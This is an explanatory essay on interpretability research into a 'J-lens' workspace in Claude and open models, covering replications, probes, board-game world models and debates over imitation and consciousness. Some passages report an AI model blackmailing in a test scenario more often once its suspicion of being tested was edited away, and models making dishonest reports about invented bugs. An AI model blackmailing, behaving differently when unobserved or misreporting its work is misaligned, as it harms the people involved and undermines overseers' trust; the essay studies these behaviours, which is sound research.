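After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens while the model was still reading the test prompts. The researchers then deleted the directions for these words (176 in the first test and 63 in the second) from both the original and the trained model.

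| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Trained model | Original, after deletion | Trained, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Roles with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the invented bugs, the deletion removed nearly all of the improvement. It had no effect on the original model, even though that model had room to get worse, so the deletion doesn't simply make any model less honest.

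The second result is weaker than the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 makes it seem, because the deletion also made the original model more deceptive. The trained model was 0.33 points better than the original before the deletion and still 0.25 points better afterwards, so about three quarters of the benefit survived. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the surviving benefit depends on other workspace contents or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

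Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment is much weaker here. In the blackmail runs, the edit changed a written chain of thought that came before the act. These tests had no written reflection for the training or the deletion to change, so the effect had to reach at least the first words of the report through the activations. After that, the text already written can again influence what follows. A report that begins "I should be upfront" will probably go on to admit something, and deleting "honestly" and "truth" may make such an opening less likely.

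Nanda likes this experiment but considers it weak evidence for the workspace theory, because many other theories also predict that the training would work. Reading and writing thousands of passages about honesty might make a model more honest in general, however it reasons. Earlier research had also shown that training a model on written reasoning can change how it handles a problem after the written reasoning is gone.

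His point is that a successful prediction should change our minds only a little if success was also likely under rival theories. Suppose the training had an 80% chance of success under the workspace theory and a 60% chance under the rival theories. Success would then multiply the odds in favour of the workspace theory by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

The deletion is better evidence than the training, because a general change in character needn't depend on a particular set of J-lens directions. But the researchers chose those directions because the training had strengthened them and because they stood for ethical words. The result is compatible with any theory in which models represent honesty as a direction. A stronger test would split the trained model's representation of honesty into a J-space part and a remainder, as in the two-hop experiment, and delete each in turn.

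### Holding the words fixed

To separate the two routes in the blackmail scenario, researchers would have to vary the edit and the written reasoning independently. They could take the reasoning from an unedited run, have the edited model read it as if it were its own, and let it choose what to do next. They could also do the reverse. Write Y(e, w) for the rate of blackmail when the edit is e, either on or off, and the written reasoning w comes from a run with the edit on or off. Then

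Direct effect = Y(on, off) − Y(off, off)

Effect through words = Y(off, on) − Y(off, off)

The existing experiment measured only Y(on, on) and Y(off, off), which were 7% and 0%. The two mixed conditions would show where the difference comes from:

| Edit | Written reasoning from | If only the words matter | If only the direct route matters | If each route contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Unedited run | 0% | 0% | 0% |
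| On | Unedited run | 0% | 7% | Probably in between |
| Off | Edited run | 7% | 0% | Probably in between |
| On | Edited run | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If the borrowed reasoning already ends with "I will not do this", the model will almost certainly follow it, and the edit will seem to have no direct effect. The researchers should cut the text off before it reaches a decision, ideally testing several cutoff points. An early cutoff brings back some of the confound because the model writes more of the reasoning itself, while a late one leaves little room for the activations to affect the decision.

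Some combinations of text and activations would also never occur naturally, such as reasoning that contains "this is clearly a test" paired with activations from which an edit has deleted every trace of "test". It would be better to start with reasoning that doesn't mention a test. About 29% of the unedited runs and 97% of the edited ones had such reasoning, so both versions of the model could plausibly have written the same text. If the edit still raised the rate of blackmail with that text held fixed, it would mean that Claude's unspoken suspicion had been restraining it. With a blackmail rate of only 7%, measuring a smaller direct effect with any precision would take several hundred runs in each condition.

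The same method works for the progress reports. The original and trained models could both continue from an identical, neutral opening, such as a list of the files the agent had examined. If the trained model were still more likely to admit that the bug was invented, and the deletion still removed most of that difference, then different opening words couldn't explain the result.

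## Repetitions on other models and results against the claim

All the evidence from editing Claude comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the claim. Outsiders can't repeat those edits because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so they have tried similar experiments on open models, most of them probably much smaller than Claude. If one of these experiments fails, the claim may be wrong, the J-lens may have missed the right direction, or the model may just have been unable to do the task.

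### An early test on Qwen

Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia worked from an advance draft of the paper, and their results appear in the commentary from Dehaene and colleagues. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and computed their J-lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000. The smaller sample probably matters little, because *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a similar lens to a smaller Qwen model that also processes images and found that the broad arrangement of the layers was visible with a single passage. With 100 passages, it closely resembled the result from 1,000.

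Several of the original findings held up. The J-lens could read concepts across languages, editing them had the expected effects, and a test with typing errors also worked. Swaps changed Qwen's reports only weakly, and telling it what to think about worked moderately well. Its middle block of layers was less tidy than Claude's and looked more like two or three overlapping bands. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. The three researchers attributed this to a possible mistake of their own or to a weaker model.

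The two-hop result is the most difficult one for the causal claim. Swapping the intermediate concept made the answer that fits the new one more likely, but swapping the answers directly worked better in every case.

The answer-leak hypothesis predicts this result. If the "France" direction works only because it contains some of the "Paris" direction, swapping "France" is a weaker way of swapping "Paris", and swapping "Paris" directly should always work better. If Qwen instead looked up the capital from "France", swapping "France" should work better in some layers before the lookup, as it did in Claude.

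Nanda, Blank and Bhatia think their questions were too easy. The questions that Qwen could answer without writing anything down involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may differ by little more than a general "capital city" direction. If they are right, the causal claim could still hold for harder questions, but the leak may be real for easy ones, so a successful swap on an easy fact is poor evidence of a two-step route. The sums would have been a better test, but they were among the experiments that failed.

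Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, so the J-lens can show ideas in Qwen for which English has no single token. In a new result, the group found that four of these tokens, meaning roughly "what does it mean" or "this sentence," appeared in the readings on ambiguous text. For example, they appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," where the break suggests verse rather than prose. "Song" or "poem" followed shortly after. When the researchers added text that made the meaning clear, the four tokens appeared less often and the genre appeared earlier.

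They then pushed the activations away from these directions. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. After the push, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. In 50 replies to each of six prompts, this kind of push made Qwen miss puns, rhymes and wordplay more often than the comparison pushes did. But the researchers call the results preliminary. Deleting the same directions had little effect, and they used the strongest push that still left the text coherent, so the push may have harmed Qwen's ability to handle wordplay in some less specific way.

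### Eleven kinds of experiment on three models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) reran eleven kinds of experiment from the original study. They used the same Qwen model and two looped models, which send activations through the same layers several times before producing each token. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 runs a block of four layers 16 times, with two ordinary layers before it and two after.

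| Experiment | Claude | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap puts the new concept in the top five reports | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swap changes a two-hop answer to the fitting one | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Same swap used for many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model names a concept that researchers added | Most trials | Never | 31% | Never |

Qwen comes close to Claude on all three kinds of swap. Its two-hop score is better than it looks, because the swap produced the fitting answer on 47 questions when Qwen had answered only 57 of the 90 correctly without any edit. In the test that used one swap for many questions, Ouro gave the fitting answer in 33 of 48 trials with countries. Neither looped model did so in any trial with number words, and neither had Claude. Doubling the edit cut Ouro's overall success from 38% to 7%, whereas it had raised Claude's.

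These swaps don't answer the leak objection, because none of the eleven kinds of experiment compares them with swapping the answers directly. The language experiment is also weaker than the original, because Wang and Reid checked whether the name of a passage's language was readable when the task needed it, but didn't swap the name to see which tasks changed.

Looped models can recompute a concept after it has been swapped out, which is hard to show in an ordinary model. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept in Ouro's second, third and fourth loops, 38% of the answers changed to match the new concept, compared with 21% when they swapped it in the second loop alone. In the failed trials, the new answer had climbed to a median rank of 7 by the end of the second loop, but it dropped to 44 by the end of the fourth and the original answer returned to first place, because the later loops had recomputed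 the original concept from the prompt.

Making the swap only in the fourth loop changed 25% of the answers, and no later loop could have undone that edit. The original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the swap was usually too weak to displace it.

Deletions gave an even more misleading result, because removing a single direction made it look as if Ouro didn't use the J-space in its second loop. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction in that loop, all 42 answers that had been right stayed right. When they removed the ten directions that best described the activation, only 6 of the 42 stayed right, compared with 37 after they removed the directions of ten random words in all the loops they edited. Part of the damage may come from deleting the answer itself, which was often already there by that loop. Still, the comparison shows that self-repair can completely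 hide the effect of a narrow edit.

Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition of its block. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" stayed readable throughout the repetitions. When the researchers stopped supplying the prompt halfway through, the median rank of the right answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within a single repetition. Huginn had been recomputing the answer, so a word that stays readable needn't be one stored representation that the model keeps using.

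Wang and Reid warn against treating all failures alike. Huginn's 6% on two-hop questions is weak evidence about its workspace, because it could answer only 25 of the 90 questions. The models also seemed to hold very few words from a long list, between 0.7 and 2.4 on average. A different way of reading the J-space at least doubled each of those scores, so the scores depend partly on the method. Wang and Reid compare the original scores with Claude's 25 or so active directions, but the six or so unrelated words Claude held from a list are a closer comparison.

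They also go too far in arguing that the J-lens can detect only concepts that are currently influencing the output, on the grounds that the lens consists of such influences. The lens averages influence over other texts, so it can show any concept whose direction usually affects the output, even if the concept isn't affecting it now, as with "Spanish" when Claude continued a passage.

### Who did what to whom

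Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space contains more than a list of concepts. A list alone doesn't show who did what to whom. For example, "doctor, lawyer, treat" could come from either "The doctor treated the lawyer" or "The lawyer treated the doctor."

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, using 2,400 sentences that varied who acted, who was mentioned first and the grammatical form. They trained linear probes to predict from the activation at the end of a sentence whether a given person had done the action or received it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

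| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activation without its J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random slice with as many dimensions as the J-space part | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space part was no better than a random slice of the same size, even with more flexible probes. The scores for the whole activation may overstate how general the information is, because a probe trained on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, did worse than chance at the end of sentences about another pair. At the word for the person, transfer to a new pair worked modestly from the whole activation (59 to 64%) and hardly at all from the J-space part (51 to 52%).

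A probe can miss information that a model uses, so Dawlah and colleagues also deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at the word for the person, in one layer about three quarters of the way up the model. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%. The model could still match people to descriptions of their professions 92% of the time, and a random deletion did almost no damage specific to roles. The result held for three versions of the lens. Qwen's accuracy barely changed, from 79% to 77%. Gemma 3 12B got worse at identifying who did what, but it also got worse at matching people to professions, so the cause is unclear.

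The result for Gemma 3 27B serves as a positive control, because it shows that this kind of deletion can damage a model's ability to keep roles straight. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the lack of damage in the other models is genuine. That is plausible, but a method that works on one model may be too weak on another, especially when it edits a single layer. The Gemma result also counts in favour of the J-space, because the J-space part of the activation helped keep roles straight even though probes found little about roles in it. Perhaps other parts of the activation record the role, and the model relies on the J-space to identify the person it belongs to.

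A third test used a direction fitted to roles. Pushing along it made Gemma 3 12B more or less likely to name a given person as the one who acted. If the push had changed how the model assigned roles, it should have narrowed the difference between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted on. It narrowed that difference no more than a push for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The direction seems to affect how likely the model is to say "doctor", as the preview reading would predict.

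This null result is much weaker evidence than the one from the probes. To check their method, Dawlah and colleagues swapped "doctor" for "nurse" with J-lens directions, and the swap changed the probability of the other word by less than half a percentage point in every model. The edit may have come too late in the network. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found in *MicroLens* that in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, editing a country at its own word stopped working about two thirds of the way through the layers, because the relevant information had already reached later positions. The procedure for fitting the role direction also uses the whole activation, so the push is weaker evidence about the J-space than the other two tests are.

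Roles hardly matter in the spider question, because there is only one animal and the prompt supplies the relation. They do matter in "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cleo". If the J-space holds only the names and "older", later layers have to get the order from somewhere else. The names would still be causes if swapping one changed the answer, but the J-space wouldn't contain the whole argument. Someone monitoring a model this way also couldn't tell from the list "model, user, deceive" who is deceiving whom.

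A list of concepts could carry relations if "Ann" were in the J-space at one word and "Ben" at another, with attention tracking which is which. A probe that reads a single position would miss this. But Zahedi and colleagues found a hint that order is hard for a model to work out silently. When they asked Gemma 3 4B to reason step by step, the right answer was often the top word in its activations before it had written any reasoning. This happened for 89 to 92% of questions that only required retrieving a fact and for 39 to 63% of questions with several steps. The exception was ordering puzzles, which the model solved only as it wrote its last steps.

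### Reading a concept and editing it

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) found that the best lens for reading a model's activations isn't clearly the best for editing them. They gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English, false claims about 25 facts, each worded in five ways. Minerva corrected most of the claims when the prompt asked about the disputed fact, but it usually went along with a falsehood that the question assumed, such as when asked how many people live in "London, capital of France".

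Minerva made 29 errors in 125 prompts. The J-lens showed the true word among its top ten in 25 of these cases and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.125). In those 25 cases, Davide and Collovà deleted the direction of the false word. Two people who didn't know which edit had produced which answer judged that this corrected 11 answers, and that deleting a random direction corrected none. An automatic check found the true word in 13 cases with J-lens directions and in 12 with logit-lens directions, so the J-lens had no real advantage for editing.

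These edits provide little evidence about reasoning. Deleting "London" makes the model less likely to output "London" and therefore more likely to output "Paris", whether or not any later step uses either word. That would also explain why the simpler lens did just as well.

The same study included a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers, and Davide and Collovà conclude that a readable representation doesn't necessarily control a model's output. The general point is sound, but this experiment is a poor test of it. The probe worked best at layer 10, but the deletion covered layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%. It's also not obvious that removing a sign that a premise is false would make a model correct the premise.

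Zahedi and colleagues got a quite different result in Gemma 3 4B. When they used J-lens directions to swap one country for another at the country's name, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs. Logit-lens directions at the same layer succeeded for 2%. They then tried to force an answer by pushing the activation at the final position towards a capital's name. For this, logit-lens directions worked from layer 7, but J-lens directions only from layer 28 of 34.

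The two studies are consistent once we account for where each made its edits. In the middle of the model, the J-lens and logit-lens directions for a word are nearly unrelated, with a cosine of 0.31 at layer 20 (0 is perpendicular, 1 is identical). Near the top, the cosine rises to 0.79. Davide and Collovà edited words that the model was about to say, mostly in late layers, where the two lenses probably differ little. Zahedi and colleagues swapped a concept that later layers still had to use.

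This is some of the best outside evidence for the causal claim. In the middle layers, pushing along a word's J-lens direction was a good way to change the facts from which the model worked out its answer, but a bad way to make it say that word. If the direction were just a preview of the word, pushing along it should have been a good way to make the model say it.

The same study also has a clear example of an unused by-product. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens showed "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the final position, just before "Austin". Across similar questions, swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect 92 to 98% of the answers. At the final position, the same swap did not redirect them, because the model had already used the information it needed. "Texas" is therefore not a step in the computation at the final position, even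 though the readings there go from "Texas" to "Austin" like a chain of reasoning.

The J-lens also failed on two tasks, opposites and English–French translation. Swaps succeeded at most 7% of the time, although copying the whole activation from another prompt worked in 80 to 88% of cases, so the activation clearly held what the model needed. The J-lens often didn't show the word at its own position. It did worst on words with many meanings, perhaps because averaging over many texts blurs them.

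Researchers have reported similar gaps elsewhere. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) attached image-processing components to language models and found that, with Qwen, J-lens directions could be used to read an image, but editing along them did not change the output at any strength. *iLens* (2026) reports that its own method edited concepts better on average than existing methods in five open models. When Gong and colleagues swapped representations of whole phrases, the models' answers moved towards those that fitted the new phrase.

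Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used the J-lens to measure how resistant models' answers are to changes in their activations. In three open models, smaller changes were enough to alter wrong answers than right ones. They made these changes in the last ten layers, so the result mostly concerns words that are close to becoming output.

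The negative result on GPT-2 is the easiest to overrate. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting both the next word and words up to five ahead. The failure on later words is stronger evidence against the J-lens, because it is supposed to capture them. But the author, a self-described beginner, did not edit any activations, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the J-lens's numbers, it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but this apparent success came from producing commas, spaces and other common tokens that are often right by luck.

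### What the failures count against

All the results in the table come from outside Anthropic, although Anthropic invited the commentary that includes Nanda's.

| Result | Source | What it mainly counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping answers beats swapping intermediate concepts in Qwen | Nanda's group, in Dehaene and colleagues | The causal claim, for easy facts |
| The J-space part says little about who did what | Dawlah and colleagues | The causal claim, for reasoning about relations |
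| "Texas" is readable but unused at the final position | Zahedi and colleagues | The causal claim, at that position |
| Swaps fail for opposites and translation, but copying works | Zahedi and colleagues | The J-lens as a tool |
| The logit lens edits about as well in Minerva | Davide and Collovà | The J-lens as a tool |
| The J-lens predicts words worse in GPT-2 | *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* | The J-lens as a tool, on small models |
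| Qwen and Huginn never name an added concept | Wang and Reid | The claim about report, not the one about silent reasoning |
| Two-hop swaps rarely work in Huginn | Wang and Reid | The choice of model, which fails most of the questions unedited |
| Poetry and sums fail in Qwen | Nanda's group, in Dehaene and colleagues | Possibly only the model or the set-up |
| Pushing a role direction doesn't change roles | Dawlah and colleagues | Possibly only an edit that was too weak or too late |

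The result about roles is the most serious of these because it appeared in three models and its probe-based part doesn't depend on the strength of any edit. The two-hop result in Qwen would be more serious if it also held for questions whose answers are less closely related to the intermediate concept.

The outside studies are also not fully independent of one another. Zahedi, Dawlah and Komanduri and their colleagues all used J-lenses from the same public collection, so an error in those lenses could affect all three.

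Outside researchers have not yet successfully repeated some of Anthropic's most persuasive experiments, including the sums, the choice between repeating and switching, and the test that splits a concept into a J-space part and a remainder. To repeat the sums, they would only need an open model that can do two-step sums without writing out the steps. To repeat the splitting test, they could use the two-hop questions that Qwen already answers correctly and add a direct swap of the answers as a comparison.

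## Whether learning from human writing makes it imitation

Someone can accept that swapping Claude's internal "21" for "63" changed its answer to a sum and still deny that Claude did any reasoning of its own. Claude learned to predict text in which people had written down how they worked out sums. A model that predicts such text well enough may reproduce the steps behind the words as well as the words themselves. Claude's internal "21" would then be a copy of a step that people first carried out in their heads.

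This position is stronger than the view that the model recalls ready-made answers, because it allows the copied steps to help produce the answer. Whether it counts against the causal claim depends on what the model copies, and people who call language models imitators have meant quite different things by it.

### Parrots, look-up machines and actors

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that language models string together pieces of language without reference to meaning. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version of this view, in which models memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process that produced the text.

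The philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme imitator in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length and store them in a machine. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any conversation test of that length, but Block argued that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

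Nobody could build a machine that stores an answer to every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of those prompts make sense, a language model can't store an answer to each one.

Changing an entry in a look-up table changes its reply, so causing the output isn't enough to show reasoning. But the table stores France's capital, language and continent as separate entries, and someone would have to edit each one to change all three answers. In Claude, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed all three.

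In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compared chatbots to actors. On their account, a model trained on human text can play many characters, and the helpful assistant is one of them. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot can reply that it has thought of an object without having selected one. If a user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

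An actor can play someone doing a sum by reciting the answer from a script or by doing the sum, and we can't tell which just from knowing it's a performance. The J-lens offers a way to check such cases. In the experiment with implanted thoughts, "elephant" was the thought Claude was most likely to name, and it was already in the readings before Claude began to reply.

### A board that no transcript contains

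Researchers can use board games to test the parrot view on text with no human thought in it. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change discs far from the new one. A transcript lists only the squares where players placed their discs.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of 20 million Othello games. A program had generated the games by making random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to copy. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, and each of the 60 playable squares was represented by a word in its vocabulary. On games it hadn't seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

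To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02%. Some positions in those games can also arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves were new to the model.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the model's best layer. On an untrained model, they were wrong about roughly 26%, so the probes weren't just working out the board from the moves.

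Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whereas the probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white. Suppose m is 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and p is 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × p = 1. A linear probe can't multiply m by p, so it can't compute the colour from them, but it can read ownership directly from m.

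Even if a board state can be read from a model's activations, it could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Othello player who hears legal moves called out from nearby, then finds two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the board. The player would naturally conclude that whoever calls out the moves uses the seeds, and could test this by moving a seed and listening to see whether the next call changes.

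Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc, while leaving the list of moves alone. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The model averaged 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers because the model partly restored the original disc each time.

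In half of the 2,000 test cases, no sequence of legal moves could have produced the board, so the model could not have been recalling a familiar position. The edit worked at least as well in these cases, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. It is also implausible that the edit simply gave the model the answer. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, so information about one disc can't contain the new list of moves. The model had to combine the changed disc with the others.

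Later research supports this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says that the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the effect isn't limited to one design.

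### Learning from human chess players

Training Othello-GPT on random games keeps human thought out of its data, but also makes it a poor model of a system that learns from people. Earlier attempts to edit the internal board representation of a model trained on human Othello games had worked poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that about 130,000 games were too few, and trained models on 16 million human chess games instead.

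The models read and wrote chess notation one character at a time. The larger, 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe could identify what was on a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a probe on an untrained model. In a sample of 100 games the larger model played, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the moves in the prompt unchanged. If the model uses its internal board, it should now play as if the piece were gone.

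| 16-layer model | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece gone |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

A simpler explanation would account for much of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0%. The unedited model often moved the piece in question, so an edit that only made it less likely to move that piece would also have produced many more legal moves.

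The fall in legal moves from 99.9% to 85.4% is better evidence that the edit changed the model's representation of the board. It happened when the model moved other pieces onto the square it now treated as empty. After the edit, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on a board without the piece. So at least 6.6% of moves were illegal with the piece there and legal without it. However, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct, so its effect wasn't limited to the erased piece.

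The same models also show imitation. Knowing how good a player is helps predict that player's next move, and a probe could distinguish strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained model. Karvonen subtracted the average activation in games between weak players from the average in games between strong ones, and added the difference to the model's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's score against a chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%.

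The likely reason is that random opening moves look like the work of bad players, so the model continued the game as bad players would, even though it could play better. The probe classified 99.4% of these openings as low-skilled. The model's internal estimate of the players' skill helped determine how well it played, and changing that estimate changed the level of play it imitated.

### From boards to general reasoning

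The board-game results show that a model trained only to predict text can form and use internal states that the text doesn't contain. They don't measure how often this happens in models trained on ordinary language.

Games make a model unusually likely to learn to track the state of what its text describes. Whether a move is legal depends on the position, so training constantly rewards a model for tracking the board. Most sentences can be continued well enough without any particular fact, and a language model has to divide its capacity among millions of subjects. Games also have an agreed state, so researchers know what their probes should find. Nobody can write down the equivalent of a board for an argument about politics. Karvonen similarly describes chess as a well-defined system of rules without the ambiguity of natural language.

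Tracking an Othello board also falls well short of general reasoning. Othello-GPT applies one set of rules repeatedly, and a narrow set of mechanisms could be enough for that. In the language experiments, the same inserted country worked for several different questions, which is closer to flexible reasoning than anything Othello-GPT does.

The comparison is also weak on the language side, because Claude may have learned its intermediate steps directly from examples. People often write that spiders have eight legs, and they often write out the steps of a sum. The Othello model had to construct the board because no transcript contained one. No single study shows that a model can both construct the state it needs and use that same state flexibly. The best evidence for construction comes from games, and the best evidence for flexible use comes from the experiments on Claude.

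Researchers could test whether a language model copies its intermediate steps from human writing by training one on a lot of ordinary text about an invented world, leaving out every sentence that names a certain kind of intermediate fact. If replacing the model's internal representation of one such fact with another changed its answers to match, the model couldn't have copied that step from anyone's writing.

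### Writing about experience

Imitation seems most likely in Claude's descriptions of experience. People have written a great deal about what it's like to think and feel, and a model could produce similar sentences whatever was happening inside it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness without the J-space. To remove it, they deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions in the first third of the workspace layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached and mechanical way. Another model graded the replies for experiential language. The deletion lowered the scores sharply, but control edits of the same size did not.

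Before the deletion, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the positions and layers examined, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. These words were much less likely in the output at the same positions, so the readings weren't simply predictions of the next word.

The same deletion had the same effect when Claude described other people, so the change in its self-descriptions doesn't establish that it had been reporting inner states and had lost access to them. Asked to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, the edited models gave detailed accounts that read like logs of events. In stories, the deletion also reduced experiential language but lowered the quality of the writing only slightly.

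Claude's descriptions of how an imaginary person with a letter feels can't be reports, because Claude has no access to that person's feelings. The simplest explanation is that the J-space supports a general way of writing about experience, which Claude learned from people and applies to anyone, including itself. This suggests that the style came from imitation. Deleting the representations also changed what Claude wrote, which supports the causal claim.

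Someone who thinks Claude reports its states could reply that people also draw on their own experience to imagine other people's. Damage to that ability would impair descriptions of both oneself and others. The deletion result is consistent with either this explanation or a shared style. A better test would be to change a particular state and check whether only the self-description changes to match.

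The experiments with implanted thoughts come close to this. The prompt didn't mention lightning, so when Claude named it, the information must have come from the altered activations. Claude can therefore name some of what its activations contain, even if it learned the wording from people. Neither result shows whether Claude feels anything.

### A workspace without an Assistant

The comparison between Claude and its base model doesn't settle the question either. The base model already has a J-space, which fits the idea that the structure comes from learning to predict human writing. But this J-space doesn't favour any one character's point of view, which also fits Shanahan's actors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the base model's J-space may be a rare case of something that works like conscious access without a self.

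Post-training makes Claude represent the Assistant differently from other characters. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the J-lens at the start of its replies. Neither word ranked high when Claude was playing itself, and neither ever did in the base model on the same transcripts. They take this to mean that Claude represents these characters as departures from its normal self.

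If the Assistant were just another role, we might expect it to carry the same labels as the others. But Zvi Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, isn't convinced by this argument. The model practises the Assistant more than any other role during post-training, so the role could have become automatic. Earlier research also gives the role-play account some support. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it found that models represent the Assistant much as they represent other characters, and that they use the same directions for an emotion whoever has it.

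The researchers also didn't delete "disclaimer" to test whether Claude would play its characters differently. Post-training may have taught Claude to add disclaimers to fiction. If so, the word could come from preparing a disclaimer that Claude usually doesn't write.

Other reactions already occurred before post-training, but less often. The "damn" that followed an instruction not to think of something appeared on 30% of trials in the base model and 82% after post-training. For words beginning with "fail", the figures were 17% and 93%. The base model had presumably learned from human writing what tends to follow a failure. Here too, we know less about what the reaction does than about where it came from.

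Gurnee and colleagues see the workspace as a solution that learning systems reach when they need flexible reasoning. Alternatively, language models may have one because they learned from people who have one. Researchers could test this by looking for a J-space in models trained on data that no person wrote, such as randomly generated games or programs. If they found one, copying human thought couldn't be the only way to get it.

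### Hoel's two traps

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. He argues that we can test a theory of consciousness only by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's inner workings with the experience a scientist infers from the system's reports and other behaviour.

Hoel calls the first trap strict dependency. If the prediction and the inference come from the same source, they can never disagree, so nothing could show that the theory is wrong. He thinks the J-space falls into this trap because the J-lens selects representations by their tendency to produce words, and the words a model produces are also the main evidence that it might be conscious. He also notes that the logit lens, which measures even more directly what a model is ready to output, finds much of the same structure.

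The second trap is substitution. If two systems behave identically but the theory makes different predictions about them, then, judging by behaviour, it must be wrong about at least one. Hoel sees an early sign of this problem in open models that can often pass for Claude in conversation but lack its sharp blocks of layers.

Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, turns the two traps into a general argument. It concerns a language model whose settings no longer change. In principle, a very wide network with a single hidden layer could produce the same outputs, and so could a look-up table like Block's:

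look-up table ↔ single-layer network ↔ language model

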